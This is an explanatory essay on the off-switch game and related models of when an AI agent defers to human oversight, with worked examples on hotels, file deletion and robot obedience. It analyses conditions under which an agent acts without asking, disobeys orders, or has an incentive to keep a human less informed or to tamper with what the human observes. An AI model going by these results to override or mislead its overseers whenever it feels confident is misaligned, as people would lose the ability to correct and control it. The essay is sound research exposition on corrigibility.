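*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) shows that Good's theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a belief that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. Neth thinks designers might well want agents of both kinds, because many people are wary of risk and of unknown probabilities.

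Even an agent that maximises expected utility can refuse free information if it doubts its own future reasoning. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth imagines that Ann can bet on the second of two flips of a fair coin, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. Either bet loses $0.50 on average, so she prefers not to bet. Someone offers to tell her the result of the first flip. Ann thinks there is a small probability ε that she would then commit the gambler's fallacy, become 90% sure that the second flip will land the other way, and bet. Hearing the result is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars, so she does better not to hear it.

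The information in that example is useless, so Neth adds a case where it would help. The coin now has an unknown bias, and whichever side comes up first has a 2/3 chance of coming up again. After seeing the first flip, Ann could make a modest bet that wins or loses $1 and is worth 1/3 on average. But she might become overconfident and make a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10 and is worth −2 on average. Refusing the information is better if she puts the chance of overconfidence above 1/7. (Neth has her become exactly 90% sure, which makes the two bets look equally good to her, so she must be slightly surer for the example to work.) Neth also proves that if an agent gives any positive probability to not conditionalizing, there is some decision for which it should refuse free information. The proof assumes that the agent's lapses are unrelated to which option is best.

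Neth argues that AI agents have good reason for such doubts. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it, and any physical system can malfunction. Hadfield-Menell had already conceded on the AXRP podcast that the available methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough for systems powerful enough to be a threat.

These examples count more against Good's theorem than against the theorem about the off switch. Waiting for an unerring human dominates the alternatives, meaning that it is at least as good in every case, so an agent has no reason to turn it down even if it weights bad outcomes more heavily or has imprecise beliefs. Buchak's agents avoid evidence because it can mislead them, as it would mislead the holder of ticket 1, who would switch to the risky option and get nothing. But an unerring human's "yes" or "no"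 can never lead the agent to the worse of its two options.

Self-doubt matters only if the agent still has a choice to make after the reply. If Rob fears it would book the hotel even after hearing "no", it has a reason not to ask. But under the rules of the game, Alice's answer takes effect directly, so Rob's later reasoning makes no difference. Neth partly grants this in a footnote, which says that when the human's answer takes effect automatically, the reason for refusing to wait is that the answer might be misleading. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that Good's theorem may be false, but that the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Waiting for a human who always chooses correctly does this, because the agent acts if the action is good and is switched off if it is bad.

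### Misleading replies

The assumption that the human's reply is always right is much harder to defend. Rob might mishear Alice, or Alice might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. Neth returns to the hotel that is worth between −10 and 90 and supposes that Alice's reply has a probability ε of being the opposite of what she really prefers. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

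Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

Neth adds that we can construct such a case for any error rate above 0 by making Rob more confident. The quantities G and H from the proof show why. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε whatever is at stake, waiting is worth (1 − ε)G − εH. Acting is worth G − H. An agent that expects the action to do good therefore waits only if

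ε ≤ H / (G + H)

The limit on the human's error rate is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, for the hotel and 5/14, or about 36%, for the folder. An agent that is nearly certain which choice is right will wait only if the human almost never errs. For the normal belief with μ = 3 and σ = 1, the limit is about one error in 8,000.

The example also separates deferring from learning, which are equivalent when the human never errs. If ε is 2%, waiting is worth 39.68 and booking immediately is worth 40, so Rob would rather book than defer to Alice. But Rob is still willing to hear Alice's answer if it can choose for itself afterwards. A "no" would lower its estimate of the booking's utility to about 2.8, which is still positive, so it would book the hotel anyway. Good's theorem still holds for this agent, but it guarantees only that Rob will listen to Alice, not that it will obey her.

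Rob expects Alice to be better off if it doesn't defer, and Neth agrees that not deferring is reasonable if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Programming the agent to ignore the possibility that replies are misleading wouldn't help much, because an agent with such a naive view of people would do badly at many tasks. Neth also sees no good reason to expect refusals to defer to be rare, since people often misrepresent what they want, and argues that even one refusal could have irreversible effects. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange.

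Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Neth, but a result from Benavoli and colleagues answers part of the argument. In their version of the game, the human first sends the agent a message about their preferences, and honesty is always the human's best choice because the agent is trying to help. This weakens the worry about strategic lying, although the result can fail when the human makes random errors, and it does not address mishearing or self-deception. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), also by Benavoli and colleagues, shows that a person who has to choose between two options she cannot compare may answer differently on different days, which looks like irrationality to the agent even when she is not being careless. A human who "always chooses correctly" must therefore also be someone for whom every proposed action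 is clearly better than, worse than or exactly as good as shutdown.

Neth describes the off-switch game as a model in which agents always defer because they are uncertain. This is not quite fair to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who said that deference also depends on the human choosing well and spent much of the paper on humans who make mistakes. Neth's objection is stronger against the claim that the game makes it possible to prove that real systems will defer. Confidence that the human is usually right is not enough for such a proof, because an agent that is confident enough in its own plan will still act without asking.

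## When the human makes mistakes

How confident an agent must be before it stops asking the human depends on how often the human is wrong, and about what. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off switch. The car is nearly certain that it should drive safely to the school, and a toddler who presses the switch is unlikely to have noticed anything wrong with the driving. The example depends on the toddler's limited judgement, so it does not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

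A car might ignore a passenger because its own plan is more likely to be right than the passenger's answer. Few people would object if the passenger were a toddler, but the same reasoning could apply to an adult. To see when an agent would reason this way, we need a model of human mistakes.

### A human who errs when little is at stake

The fixed error rate in Neth's hotel example makes a disastrous mistake exactly as likely as a trivial one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the human is less likely to err when more is at stake. Their noisy approval policy is

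π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here β is in the same units as U, and the odds that the human answers correctly are exp(|U|/β) to 1. With β = 10, the human approves an action worth 10 with probability 73%, one worth 30 with probability 95% and one worth 50 with probability 99.3%. The human vetoes equally harmful actions with the same probabilities, and approves half the time when U is 0. The probability of a correct answer approaches 100% as β shrinks to 0, and 50% as β grows without limit.

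This model of human error is generous, and it does not fit the toddler well. A toddler is probably no better at stopping a car that is about to crash than one that has taken a slightly slow route. The model can represent the toddler only if β is so large that even a crash counts as a small stake, which makes the toddler's button presses close to random.

The policy also describes mistakes by a human who knows U. Ignorance is a separate problem. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) finds that when the human and the agent have different information, the agent sometimes avoids shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational.

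### What the agent gains and loses by asking

The second theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives Δ for a normal belief and any smooth approval policy. We can derive it from the earlier identity

u(wait) = p̄ × E[U] + Cov(π(U), U)

where p̄ is the average probability of approval. The normal density f has the property that (x − μ)f(x) = −σ²f′(x). Substituting this into the covariance and integrating by parts gives

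Cov(π(U), U) = ∫ (x − μ)π(x)f(x) dx = −σ² ∫ π(x)f′(x) dx = σ²E[π′(U)]

where π′ is the slope of the approval policy, or how fast the chance of approval rises with U. Waiting is therefore worth p̄μ + σ²E[π′(U)].

To get Δ, we subtract the value of the best alternative. If μ is at least 0, that is acting, which is worth μ, and the first term becomes −(1 − p̄)μ. If μ is negative, the best alternative is switching off, which is worth 0, and the first term stays at p̄μ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the human's answer a *correction* if it overrides what the agent would have done alone. A correction is a veto when μ is positive and an approval when μ is negative, so one formula covers both cases:

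Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

(Their printed proof sketch swaps the two cases, but the theorem itself is right.)

The first term is what the agent gains from the information in the human's answers. This gain depends on the agent's remaining uncertainty, measured by σ², and on how strongly the human's answer responds to U. The second term is what the agent would lose if the corrections came at random. If approval became less likely on average as U rose, both terms would count against waiting and Δ would be negative.

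For the noisy policy, the slope is π(1 − π)/β. It is largest at U = 0, where it equals 1/(4β), and approaches 0 for actions that are clearly good or clearly bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the average slope as a loose measure of the human's rationality. The average slope also depends on the agent's belief, because an agent that is sure U is far from 0 learns little even from an excellent judge. As β shrinks to 0, the average slope approaches the agent's probability density at U = 0, and the theorem reduces to the formula for a human who is always right.

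If μ is 0, the second term disappears, so Δ is positive for every finite β. An agent that is indifferent between acting and switching itself off will therefore wait for anyone whose answers are even slightly better than random.

### The exact boundary

Both terms of the formula depend on μ, σ and β together, so it does not show at a glance where Δ changes sign. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the boundary. Agrawal and colleagues later found an exact expression for it. With a normal belief and the noisy policy, the agent is corrigible if and only if

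|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

and Δ is 0 only when the two sides are equal.

Their proof begins with the sign-reversal result described earlier, known as negation symmetry, which lets us ignore negative values of μ. To see why it holds, recall that

Δ = min{−E[U(1 − π(U))], E[π(U)U]}

Reversing the sign of every utility in the belief replaces U with −U. Because the noisy policy satisfies π(−U) = 1 − π(U), the second term becomes E[−U(1 − π(U))], which is the old first term, and the first term likewise becomes the old second term. The smaller term, which determines Δ, is therefore unchanged, so a belief with mean μ gives the same Δ as its reversed version with mean −μ.

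When μ is positive, the agent's best alternative to waiting is to act. Agrawal and colleagues rewrite the integral for Δ so that the positive and negative values of U cancel exactly when μ = σ²/(2β). We can do the same cancellation one pair of values at a time, which also shows why the boundary lies there.

Suppose the agent learned that the action was worth either x or −x, for some positive x. Let q be its probability that the action is the good one, and r the probability that the human answers correctly. Acting is worth (2q − 1)x. Waiting is worth qrx − (1 − q)(1 − r)x, which simplifies to (q + r − 1)x. The difference is

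u(wait) − u(act) = (r − q)x

So waiting is better exactly when the human is likelier to be right than the agent would be if it simply went ahead.

Under a normal belief, the odds that the action is worth x rather than −x are exp(2μx/σ²) to 1. The odds that the human is right are exp(x/β) to 1. The human is therefore at least as reliable as the agent when 1/β ≥ 2μ/σ², which rearranges to μ ≤ σ²/(2β). This condition does not depend on x, so the comparison has the same result for every pair, and averaging over all the pairs cannot change the sign, which completes the proof.

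With σ = β = 1, the boundary is at μ = 0.5. The table splits Δ into the two terms of the 2017 formula and compares Δ with its value for a human who never errs.

| μ | Gain from informative answers | Loss from corrections | Δ | Δ if the human never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.207 | 0 | 0.207 | 0.399 |
| 0.25 | 0.205 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 | 0.083 |

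The gain hardly changes over this range. The agent stops waiting because each veto loses more value, on average, as the agent becomes more optimistic about the action. At the boundary, it still thinks the action has a 31% chance of being harmful. The human would also give the wrong answer 31% of the time, so the agent gains nothing by asking. With μ slightly above 0.5, it acts without asking, although most people would want to know about a risk that large first.

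Doubling σ quadruples the boundary's distance from zero, and doubling β halves that distance. Dividing the condition by σ gives |μ|/σ ≤ σ/(2β), where μ/σ determines how sure the agent is that the action is good. If σ equals β, the agent stops asking once it is more than 69% sure. If σ is six times β, it keeps asking until it is 99.87% sure.

That second figure is reassuring only if people rarely err when much is at stake. For the belief with μ = 3 and σ = 1, the limit on a fixed error rate was about one mistake in 8,000. At the boundary of the noisy model, where β is 1/6, the agent expects the human to be wrong about once in 740 requests. It tolerates roughly ten times as many mistakes because it expects nearly all of them to be minor.

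The formula is also exact only for this error curve. Benavoli and colleagues instead assume that the human compares the two options with normally distributed noise in each judgement, and they derive the value of waiting in closed form. Their expression gives no equally simple boundary, but we can find the boundary numerically. If we choose the noise so that the chance of approval rises equally steeply at U = 0 in both models, the boundary for σ = β = 1 moves from 0.5 to about 0.52. For σ = 4 and β = 1, it moves from 8 to about 9.5. The general pattern is the same, but applying the threshold to a real overseer would require knowing the shape of that person's errors as well as their size.

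### Over-refusal and over-approval

Wängberg and colleagues object that normal beliefs and the noisy policy are often unnatural assumptions. A normal belief doesn't suit the folder in the earlier example, for instance, because its utility can only be +10 or −50. Their own analysis allows any belief and needs only the five numbers introduced earlier.

As before, let G be the chance that the action is good times its average benefit, and let H be the chance that it is bad times its average harm. Let a be the probability that the human wrongly refuses a good action, and b the probability that the human wrongly approves a bad one. If the agent waits, it obtains the benefit only when the human approves a good action, and does the harm only when the human approves a bad one. Hence

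u(act) = G − H

u(wait) = (1 − a)G − bH

Subtracting the values of acting and of switching off gives two conditions, and a corrigible agent must meet both:

(1 − b)H ≥ aG

(1 − a)G ≥ bH

These are the earlier conditions on vetoes and approvals, written in terms of the human's error rates.

These formulas differ from the ones Wängberg and colleagues print. Their main theorem multiplies the harm by the chance that the human refuses a bad action. It should use the chance that the human approves it, as they do in their proof. Under the printed version, waiting for a human who judges the folder perfectly would be worth 4 instead of 9. A similar error in their corollary would imply that no agent ever prefers acting to waiting.

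Benavoli and colleagues find it counterintuitive that the same paper models an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise their own utility. Their criticism does not affect the formulas, which use only the error rates and so apply equally to a human who is careless or tired. As noted earlier, the formulas are inaccurate when errors depend on the amount at stake. We can correct this by defining a as the share of the expected benefit that the human blocks, and b as the share of the expected harm that the human lets through.

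For the folder, G is 9 and H is 5. Acting alone is worth 4, so the first condition, 9a + 5b ≤ 5, is the harder one to meet.

| The human | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 9 | 5 |
| Wrong 20% of the time in both cases | 20% | 20% | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Wrong 5/14 of the time in both cases | 36% | 36% | 4 | 0 |
| Overcautious | 60% | 0% | 3.6 | −0.4 |
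| Catches 1 bad request in 100 | 0% | 99% | 4.05 | 0.05 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 4 | 0 |

If both error rates are the same, waiting stays best up to a rate of 5/14, as we found for Neth's kind of error. If every bad request is caught, the agent does better to act only when the human wrongly refuses more than 5/9 (about 56%) of the good ones. If the human never refuses a good request, the agent has no reason to act without approval, however many bad requests the human approves.

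The last row is the tie described earlier, in which the agent meets the definition although the oversight does nothing. A human who catches one bad request in a hundred is enough to make the agent strictly corrigible. The agent bypasses the overcautious human, even though that person would stop every harmful deletion, because it also counts the time and storage lost to needless refusals. Anyone worried about lost files would still rather have the overcautious person in charge.

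The asymmetry reverses when the agent expects the action to do harm. If the agent thinks the probability that the files are unwanted is only 0.8, G is 8, H is 10, and its best alternative to waiting is to switch off. Needless refusals alone can't make Δ negative in this case, because the agent would have switched off anyway. But if the human approves more than 80% of bad requests, waiting is worse than switching off, even if the human never refuses a good one. In general, an agent has reason to avoid asking the human only if the human might wrongly overturn the agent's own choice.

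A designer therefore can't judge oversight by whether agents submit to it. People sometimes approve actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts. That kind of error would give an optimistic agent no reason to avoid oversight. The designer has to judge oversight by how much harm the human stops, which is the term (1 − b)H in the first condition.

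### The price of added uncertainty

Since Δ rises with σ, a designer might want to make an agent less certain than its evidence warrants, so that it defers to more people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this idea by imagining a designer who builds an agent for an unknown customer. The designer knows how U varies among customers, perhaps from market research, and the agent will receive a noisy signal of what the customer wants. The designer can make the agent more uncertain by programming it to treat the signal as less reliable than it is.

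"The Off-Switch Game" calculates that the agent is most valuable to customers when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. Adding more uncertainty increases Δ, the agent's incentive to wait for human approval, but makes the agent less valuable. The paper concludes that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

Both errors can arise when σ = β = 1. If the evidence supports μ = 1 and σ = 1, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.875, so the agent should act. If the designer doubles σ to 2 but doesn't change μ, the boundary moves to 2, the agent waits, and the customer loses 0.125 on average to needless vetoes. Now suppose the evidence supports μ = 0.25 and σ = 1, so that waiting is worth 0.343. An agent programmed with σ = 0.5 has its boundary at 0.125, so it acts, even though acting is worth only 0.25.

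The loss from added uncertainty grows with the number of actions the agent can choose among, because a human who can only approve or veto cannot turn a bad proposal into a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more value was lost in reaching a given Δ, the agent's incentive to defer, when the agent had more actions. They inferred that it will be harder to give agents an incentive to accept oversight as their decisions become more complex.

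Suppose exactly one of several actions is worth 10 and the rest are harmful, and the agent has a hint that picks out the good one 80% of the time. The human always answers correctly. An agent that follows the hint delivers 8 on average, however many actions there are. If a designer makes the agent too uncertain to use the hint, it must propose an action at random, which delivers an average of 5 with two actions and 1 with ten. The human vetoes the bad proposals either way, so the added uncertainty prevents no harm and only makes the agent less useful.

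These calculations assume that somebody knows what the evidence supports. A designer who suspects that the agent's beliefs are badly wrong may think more vetoes are worth a loss of 0.125. The calculation can't settle whether the trade is worthwhile, because it uses those same beliefs to measure the loss.

### Should the agent follow orders?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar conflict over a series of decisions. At each step, a human who knows what they want orders a robot to take some action. The robot treats the order as evidence about the human's preferences, then chooses whether to follow it. The paper's example is a self-driving car, which should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

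"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a robot that follows every order with one that makes the best use of the orders in choosing its actions. A robot's *obedience* is the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it expects from choosing for itself instead of always obeying. The second robot's advantage is never negative, because it can always choose to follow the order. The paper also includes a proof that this robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. When the human errs, a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

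This robot can overrule the human after hearing the answer, unlike the agent in the off-switch game. Rob would prefer to be in this position in the hotel example. The robot gets at least as much value as an obedient one, but nobody can rely on it to stop.

Milli and colleagues simulated robots with ten possible actions and a noisy human with β = 2. The robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. It eventually gained a larger advantage with more erratic humans, but this took longer because their orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

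All this assumes that the robot has a correct model of the human. Milli and colleagues consider that assumption almost certainly false for anything as complicated as human preferences. They looked at two ways the model could be wrong.

If the robot has the wrong β, this can change the choices of the theoretically best robot, which uses β to decide how heavily to weigh the orders against its prior beliefs. It makes no difference to a simpler robot that ignores its prior beliefs and adopts whatever preferences make the orders most probable. In the noisy model, the orders depend only on the preferences divided by β, so a mistake about β rescales the simpler robot's estimate without changing which action ranks highest. A wrong β does matter in the off-switch game, where an agent that takes β to be 2 when it is really 1 puts its boundary at 0.25 instead of 0.5 and stops waiting for a person it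 should have asked.

The robot might also have the wrong list of things that the human cares about. If the list includes irrelevant items, the robot is more obedient than it would be with the right list, but it still ends up with the full advantage over a robot that obeys blindly. If the list is missing something, the robot is less obedient than it should be, because orders that make sense only given the missing item look like mistakes. It can then do worse than the blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many items rather than too few.

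They also propose a test for items missing from the robot's model. If the model is adequate, the simple robot should follow almost any human's first order, because it has no earlier orders to weigh against that one. So the robot obeys for a trial period and records what share of the orders it would have followed if each had been the first. If that share is well below 100%, its model probably lacks something, so it goes on obeying. With a trial of ten orders, the robot using this test did better than the simple robot when items were missing, and just as well when none were.

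Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. Their evidence comes only from a simple model in which the simulated humans make exactly the kind of mistakes the noisy policy describes, and they acknowledge that real people do not. This limitation probably strengthens their practical advice, since a robot with a poor model of people has less reason to overrule them.

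Under this advice, however, the robot follows orders during its trial period even when it estimates that it would do better to ignore them. The off-switch definition does not measure this kind of obedience. In the off-switch game, it would mean waiting when Δ is negative, so the agent would behave corrigibly without preferring to.

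## When the agent knows things the human does not

In the original off-switch game, only the human has *private information*, meaning information the other party lacks. The human knows U, so a rational human always answers correctly. In practice, an agent often knows things its user doesn't, such as when it has just read thousands of lines of code. Even a rational user can then give the wrong answer, because the right answer depends on something only the agent has seen.

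*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, changes the rules so that the agent can know things the human does not. Chance first picks a *state*, a full description of the situation that determines what the action is worth. The human and the agent each observe part of the state. The agent then acts, waits or switches itself off as before. Both still receive the same payoff, asking the human still does not reduce it, and both know the rules and the probabilities. A rational human now gives the answer with the higher expected payoff, given what they know.

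Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for the human and one for the agent, with the highest expected payoff. A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later adapts the game to study a wider kind of corrigibility.

### The File Deletion Game

A user wants to delete some files with an agent's help. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The agent has code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0. Only the agent knows which kind it has. Running the code is worth:

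| The user's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer running version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 only fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the agent always waits. A user with version 1.0 expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from approving, so they refuse. A user with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they approve. The code therefore runs only on version 2.0, and the overall expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

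Now suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user still does best by refusing on 1.0 and approving on 2.0. The code runs in every case except the one where it would crash the computer, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

No other pair of policies does as well. The only way to improve on 7/4 would be to run the code in just the two good cases, for a payoff of 2. The agent would then have to ask about both kinds of code, but a user with version 1.0 couldn't approve only the legacy code because they wouldn't know which kind the agent had.

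We can now compare the agent's three options after each observation, given how the user answers.

| The agent has | Act | Wait | Off | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy code | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Modern code | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The agent is strictly corrigible about modern code but not about legacy code, even though the user is rational. With legacy code, waiting is worse even than switching off, because the user refuses on version 1.0, where the code would be worth 3, and approves on version 2.0, where it does harm. In the earlier formula for the value of waiting, the covariance between approval and U is −1.

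The agent meets the definition of corrigibility with both legacy and modern code only if the user approves everything. Let x be the probability that the user approves on version 1.0, and y the probability on version 2.0. The agent is corrigible about legacy code if (3x − y)/2 ≥ 1, and about modern code if 5(y − x)/2 ≥ 0. The second condition requires y to be at least x, and the first can then hold only if x and y are both 1. When the user always approves, the oversight has no effect, and the expected payoff falls to 0.5.

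### When one party knows everything the other knows

The conflict disappears if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, even if neither knows the whole state. Garber and colleagues call an observation *redundant* if it adds no information about the state to what the other party observes. They prove that if the agent's observations are redundant, there is a best pair of policies in which the agent always waits, and if the human's are redundant, there is one in which the agent never waits.

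Both results follow from comparing acting, waiting and switching off. Suppose first that the agent knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. Let V be the human's best estimate of U, given what the human has observed. Since the agent has nothing to add, V is also the best estimate the two could reach by pooling their information. The earlier proof for a human who always chooses correctly then applies with V in place of U, so waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off, even if the human is sometimes wrong.

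If instead the agent knows everything relevant that the human knows, it learns nothing new about U from the human's answer. Waiting is then never strictly better for the agent than both acting and switching itself off, even if the human is perfectly rational.

### A better-informed human can make the agent ask less

Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or giving the agent less, can make the agent ask less often, although the two results above suggest that it would ask more often.

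In the second file example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely, and the agent sees the code's type.

| The user's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If the agent always waits, a user who sees a 1 expects a payoff of (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −0.75 from approving, so they refuse. A user who sees a 2 approves. The expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1, and every other pair of policies gives less.

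If the user sees the full version number, then in the best pair of policies, the user refuses on 1.0 and approves on 1.1 and 2.0, while the agent runs type A code without asking and waits for approval only with type B. The expected payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

| The user sees | Δ with type A code | Δ with type B code |
|---|---|---|
| First digit only | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Full version number | −1/3 | 5/3 |

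The additional digit lets the user approve type B code on version 1.1, where it is worth 3. But the user doesn't know the code's type, so a user who approves code on version 1.1 and refuses it on version 1.0 would do the same with type A code, which is harmful on 1.1 and useful on 1.0. The digit makes the user's answers much better for type B but worse for type A, so the agent stops asking about type A.

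Giving the agent less information can also make it ask for approval less often. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, an agent offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. For a novice, fixing few, some or many bugs is worth 2, 3 or 4. For an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2, because the agent sometimes introduces new bugs. An agent that can count the bugs waits if there are few or some and acts without asking if there are many. An agent that can't tell "some" from "many" has to treat them alike. In those cases, acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 1.75, because an expert would refuse even when there were many bugs. So this agent waits only when there are few bugs, and the expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

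### What the request itself tells the human

Garber and colleagues suggest viewing the agent's choice to wait as a kind of communication. If the user knows that the agent asks only about modern code, they can infer from any request that the code is modern. A user with version 2.0 then expects approval to be worth 5 rather than 2, and a user with version 1.0 expects it to be worth −5 rather than −1.

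This information doesn't change the user's answers in the file example, but it can in others. In a smaller example from the full version of the paper, the state consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. The human sees one number and the agent sees the other. The action is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. A human who learned nothing from the request would expect the action to be worth (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 whichever number they saw, so they would always approve, and the expected payoff would be 0.5.

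The agent and the human can do better if the agent acts when it sees a 1 and asks when it sees a 2. The human then knows from a request that the agent saw a 2, so they refuse if they also see a 2, because the numbers match, and approve if they see a 1, because the numbers differ. This raises the expected payoff to 0.75. But a request reveals the agent's number only if the agent doesn't ask when it sees a 1, so the agent can't meet the definition in that case.

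Much can depend on whether the human understands the signal. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound, but −840 if a bracket is failing and she cares about safety. Only the robot can detect a failing bracket, but it doesn't know whether she cares about safety. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that a bracket is failing, so if she cares about safety, she expects a value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and is willing to approve.

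Suppose the robot detects a failing bracket. In Tong's game it can't switch itself off, so it can only ask or go ahead. If the operator doesn't treat a request as evidence of danger, she will approve it. Asking would then only lower the payoff by 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the shelf will probably collapse. If both understand that the robot asks only when a bracket is failing, the operator learns of the danger from the request. She refuses, and they avoid a loss of 840 by giving up 100. Tong recommends designing systems so that people understand what a request means, or so that requests are rare enough to be informative. A robot that always waited would give no warning, since the operator would receive the same request whether or not the shelf was safe.

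Signalling does not explain all of these effects, however. Garber and colleagues also study a human who draws no conclusions from the agent's request, which they consider a more realistic model of people. This human gives the same answers as before in both file examples and the bug example, so the agent still does best by acting alone in the same cases. The more basic reason is that the human's answers depend only on what the human has seen, so the same answer applies whatever the agent has seen. By acting alone in some cases, the agent can ask only in those where the human's answers help.

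With the best pair of policies, more information for either party never lowers the expected payoff, but it can when the human ignores the signal. In Garber and colleagues' example, a human who can identify three equally likely situations refuses in the second, because the action there is worth 2 or −3 depending on something only the agent can see. A human who can't tell the first situation from the second approves in both, and the agent switches itself off when it knows that the action might be worth −3. The expected payoff is 1/3 with the better-informed human and 1/2 with the other. An agent that maximised this payoff would therefore have a reason to keep the human less informed. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study a more general setting in which an assistant can have an incentive to tamper with what the human observes.

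### Letting them talk

One remedy is to let the agent explain its request. Garber and colleagues add a round of messages, which do not themselves affect the payoff, before the agent chooses. If the agent has enough different messages to report everything it might have observed, it always waits in at least one optimal pair of policies. In the File Deletion Game, it only needs to say "legacy" or "modern". The user then approves exactly when the code suits the system, and the expected payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, compared with 7/4 when the agent acts without asking on legacy code.

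If the human can instead tell the agent everything they know, the agent never needs to wait. The user could state the version number, and the agent would run the code only if it was compatible. The payoff would again be 2, but the human would no longer make the final decision. Messages also go from the human to the agent in the signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues. Full communication in either direction resolves the conflict, but the agent has a reason to defer only when it sends the messages.

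When communication is limited, allowing more messages never lowers the expected payoff of the best pair of policies, but it can make the agent wait less. The following table shows a simple case of Garber and colleagues' example, with all twelve combinations equally likely.

| The human sees | The agent sees X | The agent sees Y | The agent sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
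| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the agent does best by always waiting. The human can safely approve only after seeing a 4, so the expected payoff is 30/12 = 2.5. With two messages, the agent can tell the human whether it has seen X or Y and wait for an answer. It has no message left for Z, so it acts without waiting for approval when it sees Z. The payoff rises to 39/12 = 3.25. With three messages, the agent always waits again, and the payoff is 41/12, or about 3.4. In the general version of the example, X and Y can be as rare as we like, so one more message can make an agent that always waited hardly ever wait.

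The example needs a small correction because Garber and colleagues' list of cases omits an option. With two messages, the agent would do equally well by always waiting, using one message for X and the other for both Y and Z. If we raise the payoff of 1 in the table to 1.5, acting alone becomes better than this option, and the general result holds.

Messages from the human can also make the agent wait in more cases. In another example, when the human can send one of two messages, the agent waits in more cases than it would if the human were silent, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.3. A designer who tells the agent less to encourage deference may therefore reduce it.

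### Is the agent or the definition at fault?

In the File Deletion Game, an agent that runs legacy code without asking gives the user a higher payoff than one that always waits (7/4 versus 1), but it does not meet the definition of corrigibility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Milli and colleagues for the point that obedience and value trade off when the human is not perfectly rational. The same tradeoff occurs in this game even though the human is rational.

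Garber and colleagues argue that it is useful to know when agents have an incentive to avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good, even if they avoid it only when this gives the human a higher payoff. They also point out that the payoff in the model is whatever the two parties act to maximise, which may not be everything the human wants. Most formal payoff functions can't express complicated preferences, so an agent could achieve the highest possible payoff by acting alone and still do something the human would object to.

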